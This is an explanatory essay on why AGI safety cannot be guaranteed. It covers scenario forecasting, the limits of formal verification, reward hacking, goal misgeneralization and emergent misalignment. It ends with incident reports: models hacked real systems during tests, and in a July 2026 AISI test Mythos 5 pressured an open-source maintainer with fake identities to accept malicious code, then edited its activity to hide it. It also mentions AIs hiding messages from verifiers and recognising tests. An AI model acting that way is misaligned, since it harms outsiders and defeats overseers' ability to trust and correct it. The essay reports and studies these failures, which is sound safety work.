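# Why a good outcome from AGI cannot be guaranteed, and how scenarios of AI futures are written and used

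## What counts as a guarantee and what counts as a scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that within about a decade, building AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organizations. AGI could speed up science and make many people richer. It could also do great and lasting harm, and nobody can now show that it will not. Because nobody can calculate how its arrival would go, companies, governments and research groups write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how events could unfold from the present.

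### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Writers define "AGI" differently. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across the mental abilities that psychologists test. On that paper's scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57 percent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not general.

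Forecast dates for AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American policy research organization. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Part of that 69-year gap is the time it takes to put a technology to use, and part seems to come from the wording.

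Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Even a well-aligned system does not guarantee a good outcome for the world, because it can still serve a user with bad intentions.

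As of December 2026, AI systems plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The evaluation organization METR tracks the length of software tasks that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts this length at about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026, and METR's November 2026 figure is up to 27 hours on harder tasks. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems' abilities remain uneven, and whether the best systems already count as AGI depends on the definition used.

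### Possible, likely, guaranteed

People arguing about AGI tend to confuse three claims. A good outcome is *possible* if at least one course of events consistent with what people know ends well. It is *likely* if the courses of events that end well account for most of the probability. It is *guaranteed* only if someone can show, from stated assumptions known to be true, that a bad outcome cannot happen. A guaranteed outcome is also likely, and a likely outcome is also possible, but the reverse does not follow.

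Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. One coherent story with a happy ending supports the claim that a good outcome is possible, but not that it is likely or guaranteed. To argue that a good outcome is likely, someone has to weigh the good stories against the bad ones, including bad ones that nobody has thought of yet. To guarantee a good outcome, they have to rule out every bad story. A single scenario that ends badly without breaking any of the stated assumptions is therefore enough to refute the guarantee, however improbable the scenario is. But it shows almost nothing about how likely a bad outcome is.

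### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful account of what a guarantee about an AI system would have to contain. The guarantee needs three parts. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of the effects people will accept, or in everyday terms, a definition of "good outcome". The *world model* describes how the system's outputs change the world. The *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does, if the world behaves as the model describes.

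A guarantee needs a specification, which can be hard to write even for a chatbot. A company may want its chatbot never to give harmful advice, but "harm" has disputed edge cases, and whether advice harms anyone depends on many facts outside the conversation. The company could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then it needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Specifying a good outcome from AGI is harder still because it concerns a whole society. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide. The highest-ranked specification encodes everything humans might want in all contexts, and nobody has written one.

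Without a world model, a proof can only cover which outputs follow which inputs. An engineer might prove that a program never sends a message containing a certain phrase, but still know nothing about the effects of the messages it does send. A faulty model also weakens the result. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error chance of one in a thousand per step and 500 steps, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 61 percent chance of safety.

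When nobody can prove that a system meets its specification, a test may have to do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates the evidence a little. A car with exactly that failure rate would cover a million miles without a failure about 37 percent of the time, and the usual 95 percent confidence requires about three million miles without one. The inference also holds only while driving conditions stay the same. If other drivers grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, as the paper suggests they might, the earlier miles no longer establish the failure rate.

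Dalrymple and colleagues also count a proven upper limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee, as does *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). This usage is reasonable but weaker than the definition above, because a disaster is still possible even if its probability is proven to be below one in a million.

### The comparison with a bridge

Bridge engineers work with limits on probability as well. In the method that Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024) sets out for California's highway bridges, the load on a component (Q) and its strength (R) are both random quantities, each with an average and a spread. The component fails when R falls below Q. Engineers measure the safety margin with a reliability index, β:

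β = (average R − average Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

where σ_R and σ_Q are the standard deviations of strength and load. The index is the distance between the average margin and failure, counted in standard deviations. American designers aim for 3.5. According to AASHTO (2010), the association of US state highway officials, that corresponds to a 2 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the strength limit during a 75-year design life. "Probability of failure is never zero", as Nowak, in *Reliability-based Calibration of Bridge Design Codes*, puts it.

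The number is worth having because it is based on experience. The people who calibrated the code collected plans for about 200 representative bridges from across the United States, calculated the reliability index of each, and added 175 simulated bridges. They chose 3.5 because it matched past practice, which had developed through a long record of failures. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 percent per decade in modern times.

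Even this number accounts only for the failures included in the calculation. It works out at 2.7 in a million per year, while American bridges fail at a rate of about 1 in 4,700 per year, and floods and other water damage cause more than half of the recorded failures. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since many standing bridges predate the current code and the calculation concerns components, not whole bridges. Still, engineers can see the gap because past bridge failures have been recorded.

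AGI has no such record. There are no earlier AGIs to sample, nobody has measured the "loads" that one would place on a society, and people disagree about what would count as failure. An AI model, unlike a bridge, may also behave differently when it is being inspected. This has become a practical problem, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often.

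Still, "not guaranteed" is a weak claim, because it is also true of bridges, surgery and next year's harvest. The lack of a safety proof does not show that AGI is dangerous. The probability of disaster matters, because a 2 in 10,000 chance and a 2 in 10 chance both fall short of a guarantee, but a sensible government would respond to them very differently. The severity of the disaster matters too. After a bridge collapses, engineers study the wreckage and change the design standards. Some of the outcomes that worry AI researchers, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future, would leave nobody able to do that.

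### Forecasts and three kinds of scenario

A *forecast* is a statement about the future with a stated or implied probability, so it can be scored against what happens. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent. The higher estimates will score better if AI solves one by then, and the lower estimates will score better if it doesn't.

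Scenarios need not carry a probability, and people write them for different purposes. A *scenario forecast* is a single detailed scenario that its authors offer as their best guess. The usual example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), whose stated goal was "predictive accuracy". It is fair to judge such a scenario by what happens, although nobody should expect every detail to come true.

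An *exploratory scenario set* consists of several contrasting scenarios meant to cover a range of futures together, usually without probabilities. The Government Office for Science wrote five for the year 2030, ranging from one in which AI progress slows to one in which it takes off, and did not assess how likely each one was. Events cannot easily refute any single scenario, but the set does badly if the real future resembles neither one of the scenarios nor a mixture of them.

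A *prescriptive scenario* shows what its authors think should happen. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". A critic would have to argue that the plan could not work or would have bad results, not just that governments did not follow it.

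A single scenario can be of more than one kind. *Plan A* makes a recommendation based on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 if governments do not intervene. A reader may accept either the recommendation or the date while doubting the other.

### Deep uncertainty

Forecasting works best when people agree on what could happen and can estimate how likely it is. Under *deep uncertainty*, they cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. In the standard definition, from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that relate the main driving forces, the probabilities of the key variables, or the value of the different outcomes. Any one of these conditions is enough, and all three apply to AGI.

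If AI systems speed up AI research, the improved systems may speed it up further. Genewein and colleagues explain that progress could then become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows in proportion to x. If it grew in proportion to x² instead, it would mathematically reach infinity in a finite time. Real systems meet obstacles long before that, and their growth levels off in an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research, so Bengio and colleagues treat a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration before 2030 as all plausible.

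Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about probabilities. Opinion also shifts quickly. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an outcome is good, because their values differ. In one of the British scenarios, AI progress continues, many workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go overseas. This outcome is bad for the UK Treasury but perhaps fine for shareholders in California.

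The textbook way to choose between plans is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the plan with the highest total. Under deep uncertainty, people have no agreed figures for this calculation. A scenario lets them ask how a plan would fare if the world went a certain way, without deciding how probable that is. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling its odds. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five futures for policymakers, written explicitly with deep uncertainty in mind.

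Lempert and colleagues argue that any small number of stories about the future is "bound to be wrong". They propose that computers generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, and that planners look for strategies that do reasonably well in almost all of them. They tried this on sustainable development, with a simulation of economic growth, population and the environment. Much of the dispute about AGI is over the relationships that such a simulation would need, and the British and Özcan sets each contain only five handwritten scenarios. Testing a plan against five scenarios can reveal a definite weakness, but a plan that works in all five may still fail in a future the set leaves out.

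## What can be proved about an advanced AI system

A guarantee that AGI will turn out well would require proofs about how AI systems behave. Some researchers argue that such proofs are mathematically impossible. Their argument builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts from 1 to 10 finishes, and one that looks for an even number that is also odd never does. It is often hard to tell whether a program will finish. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture will finish only if the conjecture is false.

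The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Turing proved that no single method can always do this correctly in finite time. Suppose someone had written such a method, called H. A programmer could then write a program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "finishes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H is wrong about D either way.

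In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. According to *Rice's theorem*, if some programs have a certain behavior, such as ever printing the letter X, and others don't, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behavior. The theorem doesn't apply to features of the code itself, such as its number of lines. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that the theorem does apply to never producing a harmful output, provided that someone can define harm precisely.

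### Why no perfect harm-checker exists

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the result to superintelligence. They imagine a checker that takes any program and any input and correctly answers whether running the program will harm humans. Then they show that nobody can write it:

1. Assume that the checker exists.
2. Pick any program P and any input x. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs P on x in isolation from the outside world and, once P has finished, does something that harms people.
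3. HaltHarm harms people if P finishes on x. If P runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
4. Run the checker on HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that P finishes, and "harmless" means that P runs forever.
5. P and x could be anything, so the checker solves the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

This proof applies to programs in general, whether or not they are intelligent. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and the same reasoning applies to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without trouble. To extend the result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and must have at least one harmful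 action available. Checking the machine would then mean checking every program it might run, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The theorem rules out a single checker that handles every program, always finishes and never makes a mistake. Relaxing any of these demands makes a useful checker possible. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate checker could work with a small error rate. A checker could also answer "don't know", and an operator could refuse to run any program that the checker had not proved harmless. This would stop every harmful program but also block many harmless ones, so it falls short of containment as the paper defines it, which requires letting harmless programs run.

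The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge makes this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. In the same way, engineers have proved that specific programs work correctly, including the core of an operating system. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

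Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected that option. They argue that formal proofs work for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be restricted in this way. This objection concerns usefulness rather than logic, and it has some force, since today's AI agents write and run their own code. Still, even if a system can write any program, its operators could run only those with a safety proof.

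### Systems built to be provable

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so an engineer could in principle run the network on every one and have a "judge" program approve or reject each output. Whether the judge approves every output is therefore decidable, but the check is infeasible in practice because even an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values.

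They therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system returns a preset acceptable one instead, so every output satisfies the judge whatever the network has learned.

Agents complicate this. An agent runs a model in a loop: the model acts, reads the result and acts again, possibly forever. A counter that forces a stop after a fixed number of steps solves the problem, as long as the agent cannot tamper with it. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that becomes less rewarding over time:

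U(t, s) = R(s) − α·e^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the running time, and α and β are positive constants. The penalty for running time eventually exceeds any available reward, so a system that maximizes U will stop. The counter is safer, because the formula works only if training has produced a system that actually maximizes U.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts is not necessarily aligned. Halting makes it possible in principle to find out whether the system satisfies the judge, but nobody knows how to write a judge that detects harm in general. A judge that checks one output at a time could also approve a hundred individually harmless steps that together cause harm.

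A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without listing them. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, in which a neural network had learned to add numbers. An automated tool worked out the network's algorithm and rewrote it as Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof is about the code, so a cautious engineer would use the code instead of the network. Addition also has an exact definition, which helps.

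The mathematical linguist András Kornai argues that no physical lock or other safety mechanism could restrain an AGI, so any guarantee must be deduced from premises about what an AGI is. His premises are that an AGI acts on purposes and can reason about the consequences of its actions at least as well as humans can. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any such agent needs freedom and well-being in order to act, so it must claim a right to them, and it would contradict itself if it did not respect the same right in other agents. If Gewirth was right, there is a limit to how badly a rational AGI would behave.

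Kornai's proposed bound depends on a formal proof that Gewirth's argument is conclusive, and many philosophers think it is not. Even a conclusive argument would only establish what a consistent agent has to accept. An AGI might accept the conclusion and still act against it, as people often do. Kornai's case that deductive bounds are possible still stands, but this bound is not yet a guarantee.

### Whether advanced AI is uncontrollable

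In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the much wider claim that advanced AI "can't be fully controlled". A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, makes a similar claim, using Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any AI expressive enough to be an AGI will behave unpredictably.

Computability theory shows that no method can answer every question about every program, but a particular question about a particular AI may still have a provable answer. For example, engineers can prove that an AI's output cannot open a valve that only a separate circuit controls, even if nobody can predict what the AI will write.

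Yampolskiy is right that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled if "fully" means with no chance of an unwanted outcome, but the same is true of cars and bridges. The claim that people will lose control of advanced AI in ways that matter needs evidence about actual systems and how people use them, and theorems about arbitrary programs cannot settle it. CSER, Melo and Kornai show only that a provably safe AGI is logically possible, and none of them has a design for one.

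### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed plan for getting such proofs is *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It puts a world model, a safety specification and a verifier between a powerful AI and the world. The AI proposes an output, such as a plan for running a power grid. The verifier checks the output against the world model and the specification, and only approved outputs take effect. Nobody has to understand how the AI works inside, because the proof can be about the output alone.

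The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however hard it was to find, so the proof can come from an untrusted AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, at which the tester knows how much of the system's range of behavior remains unchecked. Ordinary testing, including most attempts to provoke bad behavior, ranks below level 8.

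A clever AI might hide a message or a harmful side effect inside a valid answer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Many useful tasks have more than one good answer, and for those Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry.

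### A drug-design example

Suppose a company puts a gate of this kind around an AI that designs drugs. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm to a patient. The world model predicts what a molecule does in the human body. The verifier then proves that a new painkiller meets the limit, but the drug may still be dangerous even if the proof is flawless.

One possible reason is that the specification leaves something out. This specification covers only the patient, so a molecule that damages a fetus can satisfy it. Thalidomide, a sedative, damaged thousands of fetuses around 1960.

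The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physics would not tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its model lacks something important, such as an enzyme that turns the painkiller into a poison. Then the most it can claim is:

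P(harm) ≤ 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0501

A better proof that cut the 1 in 10,000 risk to zero would lower the total risk only from 5.01 percent to 5 percent. To make the drug much safer, the company has to improve the model.

Even the 5 percent may be too optimistic. The AI searches a huge number of molecules for ones that pass, and a molecule can pass because it is safe or because the model is wrong about it. A thorough search therefore tends to turn up the model's mistakes. Specifications have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm that works well in normal situations can fail once a system optimizes for it.

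### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that difficulties like these prevent formal verification from working against most of the threats that matter. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

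Proofs about biology are even harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require accurate data about its initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

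Ammann replies that a model does not have to be exact, as long as it contains no false claims. A model that shows only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part built to withstand 60 will not overheat. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell, since a virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone. This check requires modeling a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts.

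This is a good answer for infection, if biologists can model the proteins reliably. But DNA can do harm in other ways, for example by carrying instructions for a toxin. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes a narrower task in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences it considers safe, and engineers would prove only that a DNA-making machine makes only the sequences on that list. That specification is exact, but no proof would show that the board had judged the sequences correctly.

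Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof and has no hidden defects or back doors. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. This helps, but it means people also have to trust that hardware.

Ammann expects some errors to remain in any model and would catch them with software that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the two diverge, a simpler backup system takes over. Engineers then have to prove only that, for the next step or two, the advanced system will not create a situation in which the backup cannot safely take over. This approach suits a power grid, which engineers understand well and can often bring back to a safe state. It is much less useful for a mistake that nobody can undo, such as the release of a dangerous virus.

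Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" in another comment on the post. He complained that its supporters point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Someone replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects were about to test the idea.

Ammann largely concedes the point about scope. Ammann thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It is also not meant for an AI that could discover and exploit new physics. Much of an AGI's work would involve talking to people, so guaranteed safe AI could protect particular things in a world with AGI, such as power grids and DNA laboratories, but it would not guarantee a good outcome overall.

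Dalrymple and colleagues also defend world models more generally. They reason that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it can in the most worrying scenarios, then accurate models of the world must be possible. However, a guarantee needs a model that covers everything that could go wrong, which is more than the AI needs for the one plan it chooses. Humans might also be unable to read or check the AI's model.

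### What AI-written proofs change

Another serious objection used to be that formal proofs about even simple software took specialists a great deal of work. By early 2025 this was changing. Ammann reported that AI success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal math problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. The 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in Lean went much further. The objection is now much weaker, and developers can reasonably hope to verify far more software than before.

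Dickson had predicted that AI would help more with proving than with modeling or specification. An open problem in mathematics usually comes with an exact statement. Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and definitions, and people need only confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. With a claim such as "this drug will not harm anyone", writing the formal statement is much of the work. Lean cannot check whether the statement captures what people mean by harm, which varies from person to person.

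Pure mathematics needs no world model, because the properties of mathematical objects follow from their definitions. Human cells have no such definitions, so an AI that proves theorems a thousand times faster than people still needs experimental data to learn what a new molecule does in the liver.

Ammann expects AI assistants to also help with modeling and specification by drafting world models and looking for cases in which a specification gives absurd results, with human experts reviewing the work. A short program can catch errors in a formal proof even if an untrustworthy AI wrote the proof, but nobody has a comparable check for a world model. Ammann therefore advises against fully automating the modeling, since a mistaken or misaligned AI could build its errors into the model.

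## Why training and testing leave an AI system's goals uncertain

When nobody can prove that an AI system is safe, its developers have to rely on training and testing. They choose an objective, usually a score for good behavior called a *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the score is high. Nobody writes the system's behavior line by line. The reward may leave out something people care about. The network may also learn something other than what its developers meant to teach, and tests may fail to reveal either problem.

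### Objectives that leave something out

A reward that a computer can calculate is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and an AI whose objective covers only some of them. The features compete for limited resources. The paper gives the conditions under which optimizing the incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

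For example, suppose a town has $10 million to divide between schools (x) and clean water (y), both in millions, and the value to residents is ln x + ln y. The town tells an AI planner to maximize x and forgets to mention water. The town starts with $2 million for schools and $8 million for water, which gives a value of 2.77. As the planner moves money to schools, the value rises to 3.22 at an even split, so at first the planner seems to be doing a good job. The value then falls to 2.20 at $9 million for schools and −2.30 at $9.99 million, and it keeps falling without limit as the water budget approaches zero.

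The omission would do no harm if water had its own budget, or if residents valued only the total x + y. It is dangerous here because water and schools share a budget and residents cannot do without water. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if the objective can refer to every feature, or if they can update it over time. For example, residents who reviewed the budget every year could stop the planner near the even split.

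Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy *hackable* if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that if every policy based on the current state is available, a proxy that isn't hackable must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

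A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a fixed direction in which expected reward rises fastest. If that direction is north for the true reward and slightly east of north for the proxy, a step almost due east but a little to the south raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a step always exists unless the two directions are identical.

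This argument assumes that a system can change its behavior in any direction. If only a finite number of policies are available, there may be no harmful change to make, and Skalse and colleagues proved that useful imperfect proxies then exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by adding a condition, roughly that the policies do not all lie along one line. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for errors in a world model, like the missing enzyme in the drug example, but finds no comparable positive result for finite sets of policies. A neural network can vary its behavior almost continuously, so the discouraging theorem is probably more relevant than the one for finite sets.

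The definition of hackability is also very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the loss is tiny or training would never produce the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" for this reason. So the theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for imperfect proxies, but developers still have to run experiments to find out how much harm a particular proxy will do.

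### What the system learns instead

Even a perfect reward only scores what a system does during training, so several goals can earn the same reward and lead to different behavior later. *Goal misgeneralization* happens when a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

The classic example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past monsters and other obstacles to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

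A success rate alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent collected the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time, but a baseline agent managed 55.50 percent, because a character running right often bumps into the coin on the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned not to die or get stuck.

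More varied training fixes the problem in this game. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022), an agent trained with coins placed at random within the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere. But the designers had to know which coincidence to break. With a general AI model, following "be honest" and following "say what graders will believe is honest" earn the same reward whenever the graders judge correctly, and nobody can list every such coincidence.

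Language models can also generalize too far from a narrow lesson. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that *fine-tuning* a model (training it further on a small set of examples) could make it misaligned on unrelated topics when the examples were computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment, in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the flawed code was framed as material for a security course. The code was identical, so the effect must depend on what the examples imply about why someone would write it.

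Other training data has the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. They then pushed the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. This raised the honesty score above its original level, but at least 20 percent of answers were still misaligned.

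Intervening earlier was more successful in the 2026 persona paper. The paper identifies a pattern of internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, and interprets it as a persona. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas editing the model's weights after fine-tuning did not remove the problem. Adding the pattern to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

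These percentages are less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect varies from question to question. However, the effect appears in many model families, and researchers disagree about why it spreads so widely. Developers therefore cannot yet read a training set and predict everything a model will learn from it.

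### How much ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests on a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent. The *rule of three* puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests without a failure, which is why the self-driving car needed three million miles. If people use the model ten million times a day, a failure rate within this bound could be as high as 0.03 percent, or 3,000 failures daily.

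| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day allowed, at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The real rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. But the bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, as with the car, and the testers notice every failure. Both conditions are hard to meet.

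Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how hard it can be to find serious incidents in records of AI behavior. During hacking tests, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real outside systems after a setup error connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

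Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. Both rates are correct, but most of the larger collection had nothing to do with hacking or the internet. We can't learn much about a risky use from a failure rate if most of the tests cover safe uses.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also had an incident. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, which had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it left internet access on and turned off the developers' misuse filters.

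According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The unsanctioned activity started on July 25, but AISI's security team didn't notice suspicious traffic until July 28. It then stopped every run within about an hour.

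Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. It also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt suggested that the challenge could not be solved within the rules, which may have encouraged the model to look elsewhere. But it also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

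The model had called the maintainer a "persona", so it might have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and AISI summarized the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider into the notes Mythos 5 was using to track its work. Then they let the model continue, with a simulated internet.

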